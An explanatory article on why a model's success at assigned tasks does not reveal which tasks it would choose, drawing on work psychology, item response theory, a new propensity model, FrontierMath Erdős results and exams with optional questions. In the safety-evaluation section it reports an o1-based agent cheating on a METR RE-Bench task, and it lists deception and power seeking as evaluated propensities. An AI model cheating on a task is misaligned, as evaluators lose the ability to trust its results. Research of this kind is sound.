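# Capability versus propensity: why a model's success at tasks does not show which tasks it will choose

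## Ability and choice as two separate questions

In AI evaluation, *capability* means what a model can do when someone assigns it a task and gives it a fair chance to succeed. *Propensity* means what a model tends to do when several courses of action are open to it. Most tests measure capability by scoring the share of set problems that a model gets right. That score is a fair guide to the model's usefulness as long as people decide what it works on. But developers also run models as agents, programs that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and some users let the agent decide what to do next. Those users also need to know what the agent is likely to choose.

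Suppose a small team maintains a software library and has two models, A and B, that score the same on every coding benchmark the team can find. The team has three jobs to do: fix a bug that sometimes corrupts saved files, speed up a slow import function, and update an installation guide. It first assigns each job to each model many times and finds no difference between the two. Then it shows each model the list a hundred times, starting fresh each time, and tells it to pick something useful to work on.

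| Job | Success rate when assigned (A and B alike) | A's picks in 100 runs | B's picks in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the file-corruption bug | 80% | 70 | 10 |
| Speed up the import function | 70% | 20 | 15 |
| Update the installation guide | 95% | 10 | 75 |

The success rates are the same for both models, so nobody could have used them to work out the last two columns. The picks also don't reveal the reasons behind them. Model B may pick the guide because it is the safest choice, because of its position in the list, or because of something in its training that has little to do with either. Finding out which would take further experiments.

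### Terms and notation

The decision about which task, problem or goal to work on is *target selection*, as distinct from the work itself. The set of tasks a model may choose from is the *menu*, M, whether somebody has written it out or left it open. The library team's menu has three entries, though in practice a model can often also do nothing, or go back and ask, and a careful description of the menu would include those options. Two quantities then describe the model:

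- pᵢ is the probability that the model succeeds at task i when somebody assigns it task i.
- qᵢ(M, c) is the probability that the model picks task i from menu M in context c.

For model B and the guide, p is 0.95 and q is about 0.75. The context c covers anything else that might affect the choice, such as the wording of the instruction, the order of the list, the available tools and budget, and what the model has already done in the session. Success rates also depend on circumstances, but testers measuring capability try to fix those circumstances so that the model has a fair chance.

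Each pᵢ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so a very capable model may have a p close to 1 for every task on the menu. The q values must add up to 1, because they divide the model's picks among the options. If the team adds a fourth job, answering user questions, the success rates for the first three stay the same, but every pick that goes to the new job is taken from one of the others. A value of q therefore means little unless the reader also knows what was on the menu.

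Estimating p and q also requires different evidence. To estimate p, the team needs a test of success, such as whether the bug is gone. To estimate q, it needs a rule for what counts as a pick, but no test of success, since model B has picked the guide whether or not the guide turns out well. The rule can be awkward to write because a model might open the file with the bug, read for a while and then edit the guide instead.

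When applied to a model, "choose", "pick" and "prefer" describe only this behaviour. "Model B prefers the guide" means that model B's q for the guide is high on this menu and in this context. This implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything or would mind working on the bug.

### Three degrees of delegation

How much q matters depends on how much of the decision a person hands over.

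When a person assigns a task, they choose the goal and usually also the test of success, but they give up control over how the model does the work. If the team tells model B to fix the bug, it can expect B to succeed about four times in five, and B's tendency to choose installation guides hardly matters. It may still matter a little, because a model can refuse a task or add work that nobody asked for.

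When the model picks from a list, the person who writes the list keeps a good deal of control, because they can leave out any job they find unacceptable. But the model decides which of the remaining jobs gets done and which ones keep waiting. A team that gives its list to model B will usually get a better installation guide and keep a bug that corrupts files.

When the model invents the task, the person no longer has a list of options and does not know beforehand how big a job the model will take on. They often lose the test of success too, since a model that sets its own goal may also set the standard for reaching it. Earlier capability tests help less here because testers measured p for tasks they had thought of, and the invented task may not be one of them. In principle q still exists, but it covers options that nobody has written down. To estimate q, an observer has to collect what the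 model did over many runs and sort it into kinds afterwards, and a different sorting will give different numbers.

Instructions vary in how much they leave the model to choose, and their grammar is a poor guide to how much. "Make the library better" is phrased as an assignment, but it leaves the model to decide nearly everything. Even "fix the bug" leaves small choices, such as which file to read first and whether to write a new test. These choices hardly matter in a ten-minute job, but over several days of work they can add up to most of what the model does.

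### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists who study work faced the same problem with people decades earlier. In 1949, and again in 1960, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests that employers use to select staff into two kinds. Tests of maximum performance, such as ability tests, encourage candidates to earn the best score they can. Tests of typical performance investigate, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). His example was courtesy. An employer wants to know whether an employee stays courteous in her daily work, when she is no longer on her best behaviour.

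Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli extended the idea from tests to job performance in 1988 with a study of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of voided entries per shift, and maximum performance by speed and accuracy during several timed observation periods. The two sets of measures were only weakly related, so a manager who watched the cashiers for a few minutes would have learned little about who was fast on an ordinary day.

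Later studies found a closer but still loose link. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, a meta-analysis of research on job performance, put the correlation at 0.42, which means the two measures shared about 18% of their variation. The strength of the link varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. The link may also look weaker than it is because of mismatched measures. Sackett complained in 2007 that field studies seldom measured both kinds of performance in the same way and at the same time.

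Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli explained the gap by motivation. They named three conditions for maximum performance: people know somebody is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to stay focused. Under those conditions nearly everyone tries hard, so the remaining differences are mostly in ability, whereas on an ordinary day effort varies as well.

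Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), tested this on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on the websites of two computer-hardware retailers, partly under typical and partly under maximum conditions. Effort rose under the maximum condition. Its correlation with performance fell, while the correlation of knowledge and skill with performance rose, as the 1988 account predicts. Eight more students left early and gave up their reward because they found the task too strenuous or too boring. They had in effect chosen an option the experimenters had not offered, and the results exclude them.

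Outside the laboratory, Klehe and Latham had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork over ordinary weeks of the term, to measure typical performance, and over a five-day stretch, to measure maximum performance. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance. The motivation measures came from interviews about past decisions and future intentions with only 79 of the students, so the motivation results rest on a smaller group. Ability and motivation also correlated with each other, at 0.44. Klehe and Latham had proposed an explanation beforehand, which was that people are less likely to choose a course of action if they doubt it will achieve their goals. Something similar could hold for models. If model B chooses the guide because it is the job most likely to succeed, its q depends on its p, so the two quantities are separate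 but not independent.

The analogy with workers is limited because "choice" in this literature mostly means whether to put effort into a job, how much, and for how long, after the employer has settled what the job is. Target selection is the choice of which job to do at all. The psychological findings therefore give more support to the general point, that performance under test conditions is weak evidence of what happens without them, than to any particular forecast about what a model will pick.

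### Dangerous capabilities and propensities

The distinction between ability and choice entered AI evaluation largely through worries about safety. A 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues listed capabilities that could enable extreme harm, such as a model's ability to attack computer systems, deceive and manipulate people, acquire weapons, and spread copies of itself beyond its developer's control. Evaluators also needed a category for what a model does with such abilities when nobody pushes it to use them. They first called tests of this "alignment evaluations", and from about 2023 also "propensity evaluations".

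CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do as the most fundamental in the field. Its example is a model that can write malicious code but does so only when explicitly asked. Evaluators could not infer this restraint from a coding test, or the quality of the code it could write from its restraint. The chapter's list of propensities includes honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), accepting correction, and seeking power.

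Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability want an upper bound on what the model can do, so they use strong *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, budget and extra training that bring out its best performance. When they test for a propensity, they usually leave the model in its ordinary state and watch what it does, because pushing it towards one behaviour would change what they are trying to measure.

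In practice, capability and propensity each affect measurements of the other. CeSIA gives truthfulness as an example. A model produces true statements if it has learned the facts and reports them, so a rise in truthfulness may show only that the model has learned more. Conversely, in one run of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the problem. The run therefore could not show whether the agent was able to solve it.

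Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a formal way to separate the two. They extend item response theory, a family of statistical models for estimating ability from test answers. More of a capability always helps in that theory, or at least never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is the best bet. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, and both can get it wrong while being perfectly able to do the sum. The probability of a right answer therefore has the shape of a hill:

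P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

θ is the strength of the model's propensity, in this case risk aversion, and L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the sides of the hill are, and A scales the hill's peak to 1. The first curve is near zero if θ is far below L, and the second is near zero if θ is far above U.

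Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on six families of language models, pushing them towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion and introversion. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect propensity and not a lack of skill. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that capability scores leave out something measurable about real models. It is less direct evidence about models like A and B, because the experimenters induced the differences and the models were answering questions they were given.

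"Propensity" in that paper, as in CeSIA's list, covers any systematic tendency in behaviour, from flattery to a liking for red over blue. For someone about to give a model a list of jobs, what matters is the narrower tendency to pick some tasks over others, which q measures. The hill-shaped curve does not directly apply to task choice, because it needs a right answer and a list of useful jobs may not have one. Wider traits may well influence task choice. A cautious model might favour the installation guide, for instance, but a model that is cautious about bets on a questionnaire may not be cautious about which job it takes on, so testing this requires giving it the list.

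## Estimating ability from assigned tasks

To estimate a model's p, a tester assigns the tasks instead of letting the model choose them. The tester fixes the tasks, the budget and the scoring rule in advance, and gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions. A skipped task counts as a failure, so a model can't improve its score by being selective. The score is the share of tasks the model solved, which estimates its average p over that set.

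### A fixed set of open problems

FrontierMath Erdős is a recent and unusually hard test of this kind, because nobody had solved its problems when the testers chose them. They come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public catalogue of them and picked 68 conjectures for the test from the 652 problems still open in the summer of 2026. A problem qualified only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom had earlier criticised people for using the whole catalogue as a benchmark, since many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with well-known techniques. Bloom also calls the new selection personal and subjective. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two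 pairs have the same sum, and a single insight might conceivably settle all seven.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works alone, with programming tools, a computer algebra system and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet connection. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then confirms that the submission proves exactly the conjecture the testers set and relies on no extra assumptions. Because these checks are automatic, the testers don't have to find expert referees for every attempt.

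The research organisation Epoch AI runs the test and published the first scores on 1 September. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Even with everything fixed in advance, the testers had to make a judgement about the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers metered its spending at the prices of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and struck out a third solution, which had cost $405. With that solution included, the score would have been 4%. They also point out that the correction is imperfect, because Astra could see an incorrect running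 total of its spending and might have paced its work differently if it had seen the true one.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Only official runs count towards a model's score, so these solutions did not change the September figures. Those figures describe five models in late summer and are a poor guide to what AI could do with the same problems two months later.

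A score also depends heavily on who picked the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, an older Epoch set of very hard problems with known answers. This doesn't conflict with the 3% score, because each is an average over a list of tasks that people chose, and a different list would have produced a different average.

### Why a score is a lower bound

How close a score comes to a model's real ability depends on elicitation. Write pᵢ(e) for the probability that the model solves task i under set-up e, which covers the prompts, tools, budget and any extra training. Its ability on the task is the highest success rate it would reach under any set-up, and a tester can try only a few of them. Therefore

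pᵢ(e) ≤ max pᵢ(e′), where e′ ranges over all possible set-ups,

and the tested rate is a lower bound on ability. Refusal or low effort can pull it down further. The definition has a blurry edge, because a tester who trains a model for long enough is no longer bringing out an ability but teaching it a new one.

After the official run, Epoch AI's testers tried the same problems again with the same version of Astra, sometimes with larger budgets or a different arrangement of tools. Across all attempts, including the official ones, Astra solved five problems at least once:

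| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
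| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. The official score of two is therefore about what one would expect from a $300 limit, and a $700 limit might well have produced four or five. These attempts were not a controlled experiment, because budgets and tools varied together. Finding the five solutions also cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

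Three failed attempts at a problem don't rule out a useful chance of solving it. Including the official run, Astra failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, about three attempts per problem. If its chance of solving one of these problems were one in three per attempt, the rate at which it solved problem 548, it would still fail three times in a row with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. Failing on all 56 makes it very unlikely that Astra had a one-in-three chance on most of them, but it doesn't show which ones Astra might solve with more attempts or more money.

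The most basic step in elicitation is assigning the task. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly the same distance apart. A mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. Similarly, after OpenAI's Astra proved that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved it too in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The older models had apparently had the ability for some time. This evidence is imperfect, because people who repeat a known result know that the problem is solvable and which way the answer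 goes, and they can unintentionally pass that on to the model. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, said the company had not spent much on each problem and could have let Astra work for much longer.

The form in which a test accepts answers can also hide ability. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model that found such a proof within its $300 budget could easily run out of money while writing it in Lean. Better tools don't always help, though. The library of papers and the more elaborate agent design used for FrontierMath Erdős had made no difference on an earlier set of open conjectures, but Epoch AI's testers included them in case later models could make more use of them.

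A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's recent results in mathematics an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. One valid proof is enough to show this, provided the model produced it. A score can overstate a model's ability if the model guesses correctly on a multiple-choice test, remembers an answer from training data or tricks the scoring program. Open problems and strict proof-checking prevent most of this, so a score of 3% here is good evidence of ability, while a score of 0% is much weaker evidence of inability.

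### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Since a raw score depends on the set of tasks, testers often want a measure of ability that they can carry from one set to another. Item response theory provides one by placing the model and the tasks on the same scale. In its two-parameter logistic form, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

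If the library team's file-corruption bug has a difficulty (b) of 0.6 and a discrimination (a) of 1, and model A has an ability (θ) of 2, then a(θ − b) is 1.4 and P = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁴) = 1 / 1.247, or about 80%. A model with an ability of 3 would fix the bug about 92% of the time. Model B has the same success rates as model A, but it usually leaves the bug alone when it can pick another job. It still gets the same θ because the formula has no term for which tasks a model chooses.

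Nobody observes θ or b directly. Traditional item response theory estimates both from the results of many test-takers, and a question that even strong candidates miss gets a high b. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed an alternative for AI, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on. A language model uses written descriptions of each level to rate every question on 18 scales of difficulty, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The tester then looks for the θ that makes the tested model's right and wrong answers most probable.

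This search fails if a model gets everything wrong, because the fit keeps improving as θ falls and no finite value is best. Four of the five models tested on FrontierMath Erdős got every problem wrong. They surely differ in mathematical ability, but this test can't rank them.

### When more of something is not better

The hill-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose for propensities replaces the single difficulty b with an ideal band from L to U. The simplest version multiplies two logistic curves, but that product behaves badly when the band is narrow. If the band is one unit wide and a is 1, a model exactly in the middle would succeed only 39% of the time. Scaling the curve up until its peak reaches 100% would fix the middle but put success at the edges of the band at 94%, when the edges should be near 50%, as they are for b in the ordinary formula. The full version therefore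 also makes the sides steeper for narrow bands:

P = A · σ(a′(θ − L)) · σ(a′(U − θ))

with r = (U − L)/2, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

Here r is half the width of the band. For the narrow band above, a′ is about 7.4, and success is 100% in the middle and about 52% at the edges. For a very wide band, a′ is almost equal to a. If U goes to infinity, so that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic one with L as the difficulty, which makes capability a special case of propensity, at least mathematically.

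Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use two questions about pots of money to explain why the peak should not depend on the width of the band. In the first, a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101. In the second, the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $200. The model has to take the pot with more money, so blue is right both times. A slight bias toward red is enough to make the model get the first question wrong, but only a strong bias will make it get the second wrong. A model with no such bias should get both right, however narrow the band.

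A liking for blue does no harm in either question, so only the upper limit matters and the formula reduces to σ(a(U − θ)). Suppose, for illustration, that the upper limit is 0 for the first question and 2 for the second, that a is 2, and that the model's liking for red is 1. The model then gets the first question right with probability σ(−2), or 12%, and the second with probability σ(2), or 88%. Its ability to compare two numbers is the same in both, but a tester who knew only the ordinary formula would conclude that comparing 100 with 101 is hard for this model.

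### Testing the model of propensities

The experiments covered four propensities:

- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- extraversion as against introversion
- ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about, as against prudence

For each there were about 350 easy multiple-choice questions with three options. In one, the model chooses between a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. A model that chooses by fuel economy picks the yellow car, unless it has a strong enough preference for red or blue. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated each question's ideal band on a scale from −3 to +3.

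Twelve models answered the questions: ten open-weight models from six families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each answered first without special instructions, then under seven prompts ranging from an absolute preference one way, through neutrality, to an absolute preference the other way. The estimated propensities mostly followed the prompts, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between prompted and estimated levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the main exception. NVIDIA's Nemotron hardly responded to the introversion prompts, with a correlation of 0.12.

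Models also differed without a prompt to induce a preference. Meta's small Llama 3.2 scored 1.28 for liking red, while the larger Llama 3.3 was almost exactly neutral at −0.02. These differences are better evidence about ordinary models than prompted preferences are, but some of the estimates are unreliable. GPT-4o appeared fairly risk-seeking at −1.34, but the fitted curve explained its answers to the risk questions no better than a constant success rate would. A small model could also appear risk-seeking because it is bad at arithmetic, since some of those questions require it to compare expected payoffs.

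In a more demanding test, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues checked whether propensities help to predict success on questions from elsewhere. They took 360 questions, each with a passage of text. For half of the questions, the passage did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to say so. The researchers then trained a simple statistical program, which they call an assessor, to predict which questions each model would get right. One version received only the 18 difficulty ratings, and another also received ratings for the four propensities.

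Each assessor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Under the neutral prompt, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.693 when the assessor had the propensity ratings. The effect varied a good deal between models. Under prompts that made the models reluctant to answer, the score rose from 0.805 to 0.838 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.629 to 0.586 for one of the small Qwen models.

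The last experiment used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exam questions, none designed with propensities in mind. When the assessor was trained on questions from all six, propensity ratings added almost nothing (0.0015, p = 0.38). When it was trained on five and tested on the sixth, they added 0.019, or about two more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred, with an improvement for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). This gain is small but unlikely to be chance, and it appeared where prediction is most useful, on a kind of test the assessor had not seen. It doesn't prove that propensities caused the difference, because the extra ratings may also carry information about a question's subject or style.

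### Ability and tendency in one score

An ordinary success score therefore reflects some tendency as well as ability, and the 360 questions show how large the effect of tendency can be. Only half the questions have an answer in the text. A model that always declines to answer scores 50% without reading anything. A model that reads perfectly but always gives an answer also scores 50%, because it gets every unanswerable question wrong. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of question would distinguish these models without a new formula. The formula becomes useful when the tendency is less obvious or varies by degrees.

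It still estimates p, not q. All the questions were assigned, and the formula applies to one question at a time, not to a choice between questions. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a similar limit for FrontierMath Erdős, which they describe as a measure of the ability "to solve problems, not to find them". In these tests, a model that picks a pot or a car is answering a question somebody else has set, which is not the kind of choice that q describes. A model that strongly prefers red would probably pick the red pot, but the formula cannot predict whether it would choose the pot question over the car question if it could answer only one.

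## Why completion rates do not reveal choices

A success rate on assigned tasks is an average over a list that someone else wrote. If the model chose some of the tasks itself, its choices affect the average too. The library team's models A and B are equally good at every job when the team assigns it. If both keep choosing jobs in the proportions the team recorded, A will finish about 80% of the jobs it takes on and B about 90%. B's rate will be higher because it chooses the guide, the job least likely to fail, in three-quarters of its runs.

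### The arithmetic of a completion rate

On each attempt, a model picks task i with probability qᵢ and then succeeds with probability pᵢ, so the chance that it picks task i and finishes it is qᵢpᵢ. It picks exactly one task per attempt. Its completion rate C over many attempts is therefore the sum of these products:

C = Σ qᵢpᵢ = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Because the q values add up to 1, C is an average of the success rates, weighted by the model's own picks.

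Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. If it always picks a medium task, it completes 60%. If it never touches a medium task but picks an easy one 53% of the time and a hard one 47% of the time, it also completes 60%:

0.533 × 0.95 + 0.467 × 0.20 = 0.507 + 0.093 = 0.60

Any mixture of these two habits also gives 60%, so the share of hard tasks could be anything from zero to 47%. More attempts would estimate the 60% more precisely but would not narrow that range. Sorting the tasks into more types makes the shares even harder to determine, because n types give n unknown shares but only two equations, one for the completion rate and one requiring the shares to add up to 1.

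The completion rate does rule out some patterns of choice. This model could only reach 95% by always picking easy tasks, and a rate of 86% would mean that at most 12% of its picks were hard. But a reader can't work this out from "86% of tasks completed" without also knowing the three success rates.

### When the picks can be recovered

With only two types of task, one equation is enough. If q is the share of picks that go to the first type, then C = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₂, and therefore

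q = (C − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂).

Suppose a model completes 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If it completes 60% of the tasks it picks, it must be picking easy ones (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 53% of the time. This calculation works if there are only two types of task, the observer knows both success rates, the rates differ, and the model does as well on tasks it picks as on tasks it is assigned.

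Even then, the estimate can be too imprecise to use. Suppose a model works only on the bug and the import function, with success rates of 80% and 70%, and completes 75 of 100 jobs. The formula puts the share of bug fixes at 50%. But a completion rate of 75% from 100 attempts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Dividing by the 0.10 difference between the success rates gives the estimated share a standard error of about 43 points, so nearly any split is plausible. Small errors in p can also shift the estimate substantially. If both true success rates are two points lower, the estimate rises from 50% to 70%.

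The assumption that choosing leaves p unchanged often fails, because a category such as "hard" contains tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the model succeeds at 35% of the tasks in one half of the hard category and 5% in the other half. A tester who assigns hard tasks at random will measure 20%. If the model picks hard tasks only from the first half, it will succeed at 35% of them. If its overall success rate is then 60%, easy tasks make up 42% of its picks, but an observer who used the tester's 20% would estimate 53%.

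A team that can see its model's logs can count how often the model chose each task, but outsiders often have only the published completion rate.

### A better model with a lower completion rate

By the same arithmetic, a stronger model can have a lower completion rate than a weaker one. Model X has the success rates used above and mostly picks easy tasks, while Model Z is better at all three types but mostly picks hard ones.

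| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: success rate | 95% | 60% | 20% | |
| X: share of picks | 80% | 15% | 5% | 86% |
| Z: success rate | 97% | 75% | 40% | |
| Z: share of picks | 10% | 30% | 60% | 56% |

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. One group does better in every category but worse overall because the two groups are spread differently over the categories. The usual remedy is to give both groups the same spread. Z would complete 91% with X's picks, compared with X's 86%, and X would complete 40% with Z's picks, compared with Z's 56%. Z does better either way, but even after this correction, the size of its lead depends on whose picks the analyst uses.

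Completion rates also count every success equally. If a success is worth 1 point on an easy task, 3 on a medium one and 10 on a hard one, the average value of an attempt is

X: 0.80 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.60 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.76 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 1.13

Z: 0.10 × 0.97 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.75 × 3 + 0.60 × 0.40 × 10 = 0.097 + 0.675 + 2.4 = 3.17

Z earns almost three times as much per attempt but fails about three times as often. These values are invented, but Z would also lead with less generous ones. If easy and medium successes were worth 1 point each, Z would lead as long as a hard success was worth more than about 2.3. A user who has to check every failed attempt by hand might still reasonably prefer X.

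### Exams in which pupils choose the questions

A mark in an exam that lets candidates choose their questions has the same weakness as a completion rate, because two pupils can get the same mark even if one knows less and picked easier questions. *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) traces the practice to an Oxford examination of 1858, whose organisers hoped to give candidates as little reason as possible to complain.

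The average mark for each question is also hard to interpret, because different pupils choose different questions. Dovell and Buhr (1986), in *Essay Topic Difficulty in Relation to Scoring Models*, cite the 1982 Advanced Placement biology exam, an American exam that can earn school pupils university credit. The 4,129 pupils who picked one essay averaged 70.66 correct multiple-choice answers, and the 11,547 who picked the other averaged 65.23. An examiner who saw higher marks on the first essay couldn't tell whether it was easier or had attracted better pupils.

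Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, reviewed the history and effects of letting candidates choose which questions to answer, and concluded that choice does not bring out their best performance. In their view, examiners can fairly allow choice only if they can adjust the marks for differences in difficulty, which takes extra data from motivated candidates who did not choose their own questions. They thought no such adjustment was possible for portfolios, where candidates choose what work to submit, because there can be as many versions of the test as there are candidates. The same difficulty arises with agents that invent their own tasks.

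To adjust the marks, an examiner has to know how students would have done on the questions they skipped. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, measured this directly by asking students to choose between multiple-choice questions and then having them answer every question. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, give some of the results. In one pair, question 12 was much harder than question 11. Only 20% of the 225 students preferred question 12, and they did far better on question 11, which they would have skipped. The students who preferred question 11 did better than the others on both questions.

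An ordinary exam would have recorded answers to question 12 only from the weaker students who chose it, so the question would have looked harder than it was. Thissen and colleagues concluded that an exam can offer choice and be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. Students gain nothing by choosing between questions that are equally hard for everyone, but if the questions differ in difficulty, the examiner needs answers to the ones that students skipped.

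Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, identified two conditions under which the standard statistical models still give valid results when examinees choose their questions. Given the recorded answers, an examinee's choice must contain no further information about how they would have done on the questions they didn't choose. The choice must also be unrelated to the examinee's ability and the questions' difficulty. Bradlow and Thomas then broke each condition in a simulation with 5,000 examinees, who answered 50 compulsory questions and chose one question from each of 75 pairs. When examinees could tell which question they would get right, the model underestimated the difficulty of all the questions, especially the optional ones. When ability influenced whether examinees chose easy or hard questions, the model overestimated the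 difficulty of hard questions and underestimated that of easy ones. Bradlow and Thomas acknowledged that little was known about how large such effects are in real exams.

Later researchers have tried to model the choice itself, but the number of possible choices quickly becomes unmanageable. A candidate who answers 20 questions out of 50 can choose from about 47 trillion combinations. Pena and colleagues calculate that an earlier method, which estimates separate parameters for every combination, would need more than 900 trillion candidates. Their own method uses data on which questions candidates tend to pick together to improve the estimates of difficulty. It did substantially better than the standard model in simulations, but they had to assume a particular mathematical relation between popularity and difficulty, which they also derived from simulations.

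Experiments that compare chosen with assigned questions also test whether p stays the same when a person chooses. Patterson describes one in which Powers and Bennett added an experimental section to the Graduate Record Examinations, an American test for admission to graduate school. People who chose a prompt scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than people who were assigned it. Gabrielson and colleagues found no significant advantage from choosing on a high-school writing test in Georgia. The effect seems to be small and doesn't appear everywhere, but in the two-type formula an error of a few points in p can make the answer too inaccurate to use.

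### Accuracy against coverage

Machine-learning researchers study a simpler kind of choice, in which a model either answers a question or declines. They call this *selective prediction*. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as a pair of functions: f produces an answer to question x, and g decides whether to give it (g(x) = 1) or abstain (g(x) = 0). Two numbers then describe the result:

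coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = E[loss | g(x) = 1]

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on the answered questions, and one minus the risk is a completion rate on tasks the system chose. The function g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if answers with higher confidence scores are more often right.

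Researchers often trace the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived optimal rules for trading errors against the cost of declining, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). In the simplest case a wrong answer costs 1, declining costs some smaller amount d, and the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than d. Suppose model X follows this rule on 300 questions, 100 of each type, and knows its own success rates:

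| Cost of declining | Types answered | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Easy | 33% | 95% | 95 |
| 0.5 | Easy and medium | 67% | 77.5% | 155 |
| 0.9 | All | 100% | 58% | 175 |

X's knowledge is the same in the first and last rows. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 58%, but it gives 80 more right answers, because the higher penalty for declining leads it to answer more questions.

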